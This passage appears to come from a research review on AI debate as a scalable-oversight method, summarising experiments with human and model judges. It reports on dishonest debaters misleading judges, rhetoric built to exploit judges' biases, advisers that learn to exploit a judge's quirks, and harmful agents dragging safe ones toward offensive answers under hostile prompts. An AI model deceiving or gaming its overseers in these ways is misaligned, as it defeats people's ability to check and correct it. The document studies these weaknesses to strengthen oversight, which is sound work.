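People who had read the stories answered 89% of questions correctly, and other people did almost as well on similar questions after a debate. Letting the judge question the debaters made no difference. Confident verdicts were more reliable. When Khan and colleagues kept only verdicts with at least 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and judges were right on 94% of them.

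They also asked whether debate still works as debaters become more persuasive. They held a tournament between 20 debaters, built from four language models with different amounts of selection and revision, and gave each debater a rating like a chess player's. Let T be a debater's rating when it argues for the truth and L its rating when it argues for a lie. When it debates a copy of itself, the judge should choose the truth with probability

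1 / (1 + 10^((L − T)/400)).

If a debater's Elo rating is 200 points higher when it argues for the correct answer than when it argues for the incorrect one, the judge should choose correctly about 76% of the time. Adding 100 points to both ratings doesn't change this accuracy, so greater persuasiveness helps the judge only if it raises the first rating more than the second. It did so in the tournament, and judges were more accurate when copies of a stronger debater argued against each other. The stronger debaters also tended to use more genuine quotations, which probably helped the honest side more.

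Single advisers showed the opposite trend. Selecting more persuasive arguments strengthened the case for wrong answers more than the case for right ones, so the judge became less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier training had already made them good at defending right answers, which left more room to improve at defending wrong ones. In the extreme case, if an adviser always persuades the judge and is wrong half the time, the judge is also wrong half the time.

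The results on persuasiveness come from model judges. People judged arguments at only one level of persuasiveness, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same trend holds for them. Picking the best of 16 arguments is also a much weaker form of optimisation than reinforcement learning.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges have no reason to hold opinions about a story they have never heard of. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge started out between 45% and 55% sure of either answer. Such tasks therefore cannot show whether debate corrects a false belief the judge already holds.

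In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19, a subject they already had opinions on, before and after hearing AI arguments. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged, at 61.4% before and 60.0% after. Among people with mainstream views, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% with debate and fell from 63.4% to 55.9% with consultancy.

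A group based mainly at the University of Buenos Aires tested less familiar subjects in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which the NeurIPS conference accepted in 2026. They wrote 100 pairs of claims about ten scientific and technological developments, such as mirror molecules, nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. In one pair, the true claim is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so held back an existing market. The false one is that the country funded exploratory research and then decided such flights weren't viable.

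Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, and each copy had three turns of at most 100 words. The judges were non-experts who had agreed not to look anything up. The debaters' advantage over them was what Claude had learned in training and its skill at arguing, not a hidden story they could quote from.

Before the debate, each participant chose between two general statements, for example that people have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. The team kept roughly equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs. Participants then chose between the two specific claims and said how confident they were.

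Accuracy after a debate can be misleading on its own. If 60% of judges are right afterwards, those judges may have already known the answer, or the debate may have corrected some judges and misled just as many. Asking the same judges before and after the debate distinguishes these cases.

The study involved 507 people in five experiments, but the main result comes from the 92 who each judged one debate alone. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another 80 people talked to a single adviser, and their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

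| | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Right beforehand | 38 of 92 | 41 of 80 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Right afterwards | 53 of 92 | 39 of 80 |

The adviser changed a larger share of people's minds than the debate did, but moved slightly more of them away from the truth than towards it. It also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 after debates.

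The final scores alone are weak evidence for debate, because a gap of nine percentage points between groups this small could easily be chance. The changes of mind are more convincing, even though the debate group started lower and had more room to improve. Only four of the 38 people who were right at first switched to the wrong claim, whereas about half would have done so if they had simply guessed again.

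Even so, 57.6% is not much better than guessing. People who started with a false general belief improved from 20% to 44%, so most of them still chose the wrong claim. The earlier finding that less confident judges gained more from debate could be due to chance, since the difference was only about four percentage points.

In another experiment, 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. Their accuracy was 50.6% on the claim they were asked about before the debate and 58.4% on the new one. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit of debate carries over to related claims. But 58.4% is not statistically distinguishable from guessing, so there is little evidence for this yet.

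### Several judges

The researchers also put the answers of people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and took a majority vote in each group. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When confident judges were given more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest final accuracy in the human experiments.

The gain from voting looks larger than the individual gain partly because a majority vote among independent judges moves accuracy further from 50%. If three such judges are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability p²(3 − 2p). This is 45.5% when p is 47% and 64.8% when p is 60%, so a 13-point rise for individuals becomes a 19-point rise for the group. In the actual groups, individuals improved by about 13 points and the vote improved by 19.4.

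Voting didn't remove errors that most of the group shared. In groups where most members started with a false general belief, the majority was right only 42% of the time after the debate.

Discussing the debate afterwards did not clearly improve accuracy. Some participants read the debate, then discussed it for three to ten minutes in small groups with a neutral coordinator. Reading the debate had raised their accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0%. After the discussion it was 62.2%, although they had become more confident. Others discussed the debate with two AI models that argued for opposite claims. Their accuracy rose from 50.5% to 54.3% after the debate and to 57.1% after the discussion, but these changes were small enough to be due to chance.

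### The same debates with model judges

Model judges usually answered correctly even before reading the debates. When the judges had no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after it read the debates. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop may be due to chance, and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The other leading models' accuracy hardly changed.

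To make the models start with false beliefs as often as people did, the researchers told half of the judges to believe the true general statement and half to believe the false one. Debate then moved Claude Sonnet 4 further towards the belief it had been given. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one, though neither change was statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, with its overall accuracy rising from 50.3% to 60.1%. A model told to hold a belief may only be following instructions, so it is an imperfect stand-in for a mistaken person.

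When a panel of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach agreement, discussion reduced its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges who held the minority view tended to give in, and in panels of copies they abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. But discussion helped panels of seven judges based on different models, raising accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Since those judges also had different personas, the experiment doesn't show which kind of diversity helped.

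The researchers suggest that debate helps judges more when it gives them information they lack than when it has to change an existing belief. That would explain why Khan and colleagues' model judges, which had no prior information about the stories, gained so much more. The explanation fits the human results less well, because most of the gain there came from people with false general beliefs.

### Is a single adviser the right comparison?

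People can easily do better than an adviser who is wrong half the time. But real models are right much more often on many questions, and people know this. If people mostly accept the model's answers, they may score well without catching any of its mistakes.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people answered hard questions with the help of a chatbot. The pairs did better than either people or the model alone. But on the questions that tested factual knowledge, people who ended up right had exchanged fewer messages with the model than those who ended up wrong (4.5 on average, against 5.6), and accuracy was highest when people hadn't talked to it at all. These results cast doubt on the experiment as evidence that people can get good answers out of an unreliable model by questioning it.

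Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often answered when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of a set of two-choice questions and would guess the rest, while the model gets 70% of every kind of question right. Alone, the person scores 65%. If they answer what they know and accept the model's answer elsewhere, they score

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.79,

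which beats both. Yet they have only corrected the model on questions they could already answer. Once the model knows everything the person knows, they correct nothing.

Harder questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, so the link between short conversations and right answers doesn't prove that one causes the other. There was no such link on questions about long stories that people had no time to read, where they would have had little knowledge of their own to use.

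The team then ran two experiments. In the first, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions while chatting with GPT-3.5, which scored 75% alone. People who only chatted with the model scored 69%. Those who also saw a one-turn debate, with arguments for both answers, scored 73%, still below the model.

The main experiment, which did not involve debate, gave each of 106 people 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer. People with this guidance were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted every answer from GPT-4.

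Doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, though GPT-4's suggestions for what to research may have been part of the problem. Experts thought that only 39% of its suggestions for the questions it got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert to the right answer.

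An opponent might help here, because it has a reason to look for the contradictory fact and show it to the judge. The experiment doesn't test that, and Recchia and colleagues don't claim that it counts against longer debates. But they knew of no published experiment in which people overseeing a leading model did better with a method like debate than with the model's own preferred answer.

The Buenos Aires experiment doesn't fill that gap. Gemini 3 Flash got 93% of the claims right before reading any debate, so someone who accepted all its answers would have done far better than the people who judged debates. But accepting a model's answers works only if it answers honestly, and debate is meant for cases where nobody can assume that. A fairer test would use a model that is usually right but sometimes lies, without telling the judge when.

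### What a hidden story can stand in for

Hiding a story from the judge is a convenient way to simulate debaters who are more capable than the judge, but it reproduces only part of the problem. The judge lacks a fact, which a debater can supply in a sentence or two. This is like the wrong dose in the medical example, where an honest debater quotes the trial's table and the judge sees the mistake. It is less like the dispute over the right statistical test, where the judge may read every relevant sentence and still not understand who is right.

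Flaws in an argument about a short story are also fairly easy to find. If a debater misrepresents a scene, the opponent can search the text for the passage that contradicts the claim, so a dishonest debater can rarely hide a flaw when the story is only 28,000 characters long. In OpenAI's physics debates, by contrast, honest debaters lost because nobody could locate the false step in the argument, although both sides had the same information.

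Verified quotations restrict the dishonest debater further. Khan and colleagues found that their model judge became less accurate when they removed the quotations, but more accurate than in the normal debates when they removed everything else, so the debaters' own words were helping the dishonest side. The researchers acknowledge that without trustworthy quotations, a debater could invent another version of the story and the judge could not tell. Debate about real events needs some equivalent, such as data or documents that both sides accept.

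Questions about little-known facts are somewhat less artificial, because the debaters have no special text and the judges may hold real misconceptions. But most of the claims in the Buenos Aires experiment can be checked with one search, so they provide little evidence about long chains of reasoning. The judges had difficulty because they didn't know the subject and weren't allowed to look it up.

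The liar also couldn't choose the question in any of these experiments, because the researchers picked the questions and the false answers, then assigned somebody to defend each one. An average accuracy of 88% doesn't show how many of the mistakes are systematic mistakes that an agent could learn to steer towards. The Buenos Aires researchers say that their results concern average performance, not the worst claims an adversary could find.

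Findings by Michael and colleagues hint that such claims exist. In their human debates, the dishonest debater had played on a false intuition of the judge's in 29% of the mistaken verdicts.

### Rhetoric designed to mislead

A more direct test gives one side arguments designed to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) did this with four detective stories. The debaters knew the story, and the judge learned about the case only from them. One debater argued that the real culprit was guilty, and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many readers had suspected.

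For each story, the team wrote an ordinary debate and 16 altered versions in which one side used a manipulative style, such as repeating an early impression, writing at greater length, committing logical fallacies or using impressive jargon. The manipulative side was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so the experiment could separate the effect of the style from the effect of the truth.

Each of the 369 participants judged one debate. On average, the manipulative style moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using it, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2, so switching which side used it changed the verdict by about 17 points. The four styles had similar estimated effects, but the samples were too small to confirm the effect of any single style.

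People who correctly identified the manipulative side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. This suggests an opponent could help by pointing out the manipulation, but the experiment didn't test that. Liu and colleagues rewrote only the manipulative side's speeches, so the opponent was still answering the original versions. They also kept only changes that moved at least one of six model judges' verdicts towards the manipulative side and none away from it. The result shows people are susceptible to these styles, but it probably overstates how well they would work against an opponent who could respond.

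Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side, which accused the real culprit, spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain the difference, because the honest side always went first in two of the stories and second in the other two, and the second pair may have been harder.

Liu and colleagues told their debaters which tricks to use. A model trained to win would have to discover tricks itself, and might find some that nobody has thought to test. Michael and colleagues had already suggested that their own human debaters may have missed a dishonest strategy that works. They thought it might take AI debaters under much stronger pressure to win to find out whether one exists.

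## Do model judges catch more errors, and do debating models resist hostile inputs?

People cannot read the millions of exchanges that a training run produces, so debate can supervise training only if models do most of the judging. In most experiments, model judges have caught more errors after a debate than after hearing a single adviser. But they have often done no better after a debate than alone or after reading two independent arguments. There is less evidence on whether debating models resist hostile inputs, and it is mixed.

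### What the 2024 experiments found

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran debates on nine sets of questions at Google DeepMind. Gemini Pro 1.5 made the arguments, and the same model and three weaker ones acted as judges. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy in every case. When the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't, all but the weakest judge were also more accurate with debate than when answering unaided. Judges were more accurate still when they were given the article.

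When nobody had a hidden article, debate hardly helped. GPT-3.5 did a little better than when answering alone, and Gemini Pro 1.0's result could be due to chance. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, and the strongest, Gemini Pro 1.5, both did better without debate.

Kenton and colleagues also studied advisers that argued for the answer they would have chosen themselves, because an adviser that has to defend the wrong answer half the time is easy to beat. The advisers' chosen answers were right for 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the question type. Judges mostly agreed with the adviser, even when it was wrong. When an opponent argued for the other answer, judges caught many more of the wrong choices but also rejected more of the right ones.

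These debaters had not been trained to debate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to argue against copies of itself about stories the judge could not see. At each turn, they generated two versions of a speech, played out the rest of the debate from both, and trained the model towards the version that left the judge more confident in the speaker's side. The training never used the correct answers. After training, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. An adviser trained the same way but without an opponent became more persuasive but did not improve the judge's accuracy.

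The debater also learned to quote nearly twice as many words from the story, whereas the adviser learned mostly to repeat quotations it had already used. When Arnesen and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge instead, it ranked the debaters almost exactly as the original judge had (a correlation of 0.98) but agreed much less about the advisers (0.51). The advisers had probably learned to exploit some quirks of the judge they trained against, and having an opponent seems to have made this less rewarding for the debaters.

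It is less clear that the debaters' replies to each other did any good:

| What the judge read | Right answers |
|---|---|
| One adviser | 68% |
| Two advisers, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Two advisers' arguments side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

The two advisers never saw each other's arguments, so most of the nine-point gain came from hearing a case for each answer. Judges were also just as accurate after one-round debates, in which nobody could reply.

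Oversight is harder when a system is much more capable than its judge. Engels, Baek and colleagues estimated in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time against a system 400 Elo points above the first trusted judge, even with intermediate models between the two. They estimated lower success rates against stronger systems.

### Debate as a source of training labels

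Developers can test a computer program automatically, but somebody has to score an essay or a research plan. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, asked whether debate gives better scores when the judge is weaker than the model it is scoring. Their procedure has four steps:

1. A strong model, the proposer, writes a solution.
2. A critic reads the solution and says whether it agrees.
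3. Proposer and critic each give two speeches. They speak at the same time, so neither sees the other's speech until the next round.
4. A weaker model reads everything and labels the solution right or wrong.

In training, the judge's label would become the proposer's reward. The proposer argues for its own solution and the critic may agree, so neither has to argue against its own assessment. For comparison, the judge also labelled solutions that the proposer had defended without a critic.

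The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 collection. The judge could see the whole problem and solution. Automatic tests for the programs, or known answers for the puzzles, then showed whether the label was right.

Accuracy would flatter a judge that approves everything. If 80 of 100 solutions are right, such a judge is 80% accurate without catching a single error. Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1, which averages a score for the right solutions and a score for the wrong ones. Each score is

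F1 = 2h / (2h + f + m),

where h is the number of solutions the judge correctly gives a label, f is the number it wrongly gives that label, and m is the number that should have had the label but didn't get it. The judge that approves everything scores 160/180 = 0.89 on the right solutions and 0 on the wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.44.

| Task | Proposer | Judge | Change in macro-F1 with a critic (points out of 100) |
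|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The two small changes could easily be due to chance, but the three large ones are statistically significant. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the first gain shrank to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues treat as the safer estimate. They report that a second adviser without a critic did not close the gap on the programming problems, so extra computation alone doesn't seem to explain the benefit.

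Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected right ones about as often as before. Approving fewer wrong solutions is the more useful kind of improvement for training. If a run produces 100,000 wrong solutions and the judge approves 30% of them, a ten-point cut reduces the number of wrongly rewarded solutions from 30,000 to 20,000. But those 20,000 still train the model to make errors the judge misses. Elasky and colleagues did not train a model on these labels, so it is unknown how long the improvement would last once a model was learning to exploit the judge.

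### When the critic stops helping

Elasky and colleagues found two differences between the three judges that benefited and the two that didn't. One was how well the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones. In the successful pairings, the critic was clearly better at this than a judge that saw only the solution. In the gpt-oss pairing it was slightly worse, and in the Qwen3-4B pairing it was better by less than a point.

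The judges also differed in whether they worked through the problem themselves. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the three judges that benefited had worked through it at least 88% of the time, with or without a critic. For gpt-oss-20B, the rate fell from 82% when it heard only the proposer to 31% after a debate, and for Qwen3-4B it fell from 67% to 53%. These two judges tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

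The judges tended to stop checking once they received a critique. This did little damage here because the critics were about as good as the judges and had no incentive to mislead them, but a dishonest critic could easily exploit it.

Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show which condition matters more. With only five pairings, the explanation is a well-supported guess, as the paper more or less acknowledges.

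Replies again made no difference. In the successful pairings, judges that saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement gave the same verdict as after a full debate 94% to 99% of the time. This may be because replies had little to correct. The critics mostly erred by approving wrong solutions rather than inventing flaws, and a proposer's reply won't reveal a flaw the critic missed. Critics trained to persuade may invent more problems, as CriticGPT did, and the proposer's reply could then matter a good deal.

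A correct verdict doesn't prove that the judge found the error. A judge might reject the medical summary over its statistics when the real problem is the dose. Most debate experiments would count that as a success, but training on it would reward a false complaint. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) collected solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the invented language Lojban, with experts' notes on what was wrong with the flawed ones. They scored separately whether a model called a solution flawed and whether it named the error the expert found. The collection includes arguments that reach the right verdict on a program but misidentify its errors.

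### Letting the advisers change their minds

If replies to an opponent add so little, perhaps the two sides should cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) borrowed a procedure from human mediation. Two advisers start with different answers. In each round they look for the crux, the premise or step they disagree about, and then each keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five rounds. A weaker judge then reads the transcript and answers the question. In the debates used for comparison, the advisers could not change sides.

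The researchers used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two advisers was right at first. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

| How the answer was chosen | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% |
| Two independent arguments | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% |
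| Always taking the stronger adviser's answer | 64.4% | 64.9% |

Overall, judges were right 62.1% of the time after disagreement resolution, a cooperative method, and 49.2% after debate. Disagreement resolution did better in 10 of 12 comparisons, and in eight of those the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero.

But debate was a very weak competitor here. Since one of the two answers was always right, tossing a coin between them would have scored 50%. Jiang and colleagues write that the interactive methods generally outperformed independent arguments, yet in their own results debate did worse than independent arguments in eight of 12 comparisons. And with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who ignored the discussion and always sided with Claude would have beaten every method. (A real judge might not know which adviser was stronger.)

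The benefit of cooperation may also depend on the judge. For the GPT-4o and Claude pair, Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a judge and ranked the three judges by how well they did alone. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 percentage points of accuracy with the weakest judges and lost by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the stronger ones. The paper reports no significance test for these differences. With three judges and three sets of questions, each figure seems to average only three comparisons, and individual comparisons for this pair ranged from −6.8 to +15.9 points. That is too little data to establish that weak judges gain most from having the dispute settled for them, though the explanation makes sense.

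The advisers agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, as judge, rejected their shared answer only twice in 607. When the advisers agreed on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, the judge almost always accepted it.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are honest, and say that both methods are similarly vulnerable if they aren't. But disagreement resolution, the cooperative method, seems more vulnerable than debate. A persuasive liar only has to win over the other adviser, and the judge will probably follow, whereas in a debate an honest adviser has to keep objecting until the end.

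### Who gives way?

Agreement is useful only if advisers give up wrong answers more readily than right ones. Jiang and colleagues report how often each model kept or changed a right or wrong answer, and the following rates are calculated from their figures.

| Adviser | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
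| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

GPT-4o changed its answer nearly every time it could, whether the answer was right or wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its answer less often but was hardly better at telling when it should. Only Kimi K2 Thinking was much more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one, which probably helps explain why its pair did best. Nobody had told any of these models to mislead its partner, so even an honest but mistaken agent can talk another out of a correct answer. The panels of identical Claude judges in the Buenos Aires experiment had a similar weakness.

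The advisers' confidence was of little use in spotting their errors. Judging from the paper's calibration scores, all four models must have claimed high confidence in more than half of their wrong answers.

Debaters also overestimate their chances of winning. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 policy debates among ten models and had each debater privately estimate its chance of winning after every speech. Since only one side can win, the estimates should average 50%. They averaged 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% by the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides' final estimates were at least 75%.

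A model might reasonably expect to beat a weaker opponent, so Prasad and Nguyen also had models debate copies of themselves and told them that their opponent was equally capable. Average confidence still rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When they told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, confidence rose from 50% to 57.1%. When they didn't state the odds, confidence rose least if they asked the models to think about how they might lose, from 67% to 70%.

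These policy motions had no answer key, and a model can expect to win a debate on one without believing a false answer. But several versions of debate need agents that can tell when they are losing. In prover-estimator debate, for example, Bob's only job is to give accurate probabilities. His payoff would penalise overconfidence during training, so he might learn to give better estimates than these models, which had no such training.

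According to Prasad and Nguyen, an experiment by Agarwal and Khanna (2025) found that confident, wordy reasoning could persuade models to accept falsehoods.

### Groups of models under hostile prompts

Some researchers use the word "debate" for a discussion with no judge and no fixed sides. Each model answers a question, reads the others' answers and revises its own. *Combating Adversarial Attacks with Multi-Agent Debate* (Chern, Fan and Liu, 2024) tested whether such discussions make models safer when the question is hostile, for example a request for help with a crime. The test used 100 opening messages that people had written to provoke harmful answers from other models.

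A classifier scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be offensive. Some agents had instructions to be harmless and others to be harmful. In the following results, the harmful agent was also a version of Llama 2 whose safety training had been largely undone.

| Agent | First answer | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, revising alone | 0.621 | 0.527 |
| Harmful, with another harmful agent | 0.619 | 0.519 to 0.532 |
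| Harmful, with a safe agent | 0.620 | 0.426 |
| Safe, with a harmful agent | 0.279 | 0.358 |

For a harmful agent, talking to another harmful agent was no better than revising alone. Talking to a safe agent did help, but the safe agent's answers got worse. They got worse by about as much when its partner was an ordinary model, so the discussion format may be partly the cause. Whether discussion makes a system safer therefore depends on which agent's answer the user receives, and a system that returns the safe agent's answer would have done better without the discussion.

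Llama 2 without safety training did no better when it talked to a safe agent than when it revised alone. Its score fell from 0.570 to 0.427 with the safe agent and from 0.552 to 0.405 alone.

The worst result came from an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. A copy with neutral instructions started at 0.198. After two rounds in a group that included a harmful copy of the same model, it scored 0.671, about the same as the harmful copy's initial 0.672. The harmful copy also got worse, rising to 0.826. So a harmful member can make a well-behaved one worse, as well as resist correction itself.

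These models are several generations old, and current ones may be much harder to corrupt. The classifier was also far from perfect, and an answer can be harmful without being offensive. A more basic limitation is that the hostile messages were fixed in advance. The experiment measured how groups respond to attacks written for other systems, but an attacker who knew about the group could look for a message that worked on all its members, or target the member whose answer the others were likely to copy.

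### Copies that share an error

In self-play, both debaters have the same training data and weights. They differ only in their instructions, what they have read during the debate, and the random sampling of their outputs.

A copy can still be a useful critic. Many errors are slips that a second look will catch, and a model whose task is to find faults has a reason to look. In every pairing that Elasky and colleagues tested, the debating model was better at checking solutions than at producing them. It solved 60% to 74% of the problems itself, and its verdicts on solutions were right 76% to 91% of the time. (The figures aren't quite comparable, because somebody who guesses will be right about half the time on a yes-or-no question.)

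A critic catches fewer errors when it shares the model's misconceptions. Suppose a model gets 100 out of 1,000 answers wrong, and a critic independently misses 20% of these, so 20 errors get through. If half of the 100 errors instead come from a false belief that the critic shares, it approves all 50 of those and misses 20% of the rest, so 60 get through. Adding more critics with the same false belief would catch more of the other errors but none of those 50.

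Most debate experiments can't detect this problem. When researchers use an answer key to assign one debater to each side, someone always argues for the correct answer, even if neither debater would have chosen it. Jiang and colleagues kept only questions on which the advisers disagreed, which excluded any mistake that both advisers made from the start. Elasky and colleagues' design allows shared mistakes, because the critic may agree with a wrong solution. Critics often did so, and the paper lists only one debating model for each judge, so the proposer and critic appear to have been copies of the same model. Some of those approvals may reflect a shared misconception, although two unrelated models could also both fail on a hard problem.

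The judge can also share the debaters' error. In all five of Elasky and colleagues' pairings, the judge came from the same model family as the debaters. Kenton and colleagues noticed that their Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 as a less persuasive debater than its general ability would suggest, and wondered whether judges prefer arguments from their own model family.

Giving copies of a model different roles may help a little. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025), a survey of models used as evaluators, describes ChatEval, a system in which several agents discuss the quality of an answer. The discussion helped less when all the agents had the same persona. But a persona changes what a model pays attention to, not what it learned in training, so a copy playing a sceptical statistician may still make the same statistical errors as the other copies.

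Using different models addresses the cause more directly but makes the contest less even. On the questions where they disagreed, Claude Sonnet 4 was right nearly twice as often as GPT-4o. Different models can also make the same mistakes, as Szegedy and colleagues' image networks did. To measure how much using a different model helps, developers could give the same wrong answers to a copy of the model that wrote them and to an unrelated model of similar strength, then count how many each approves.
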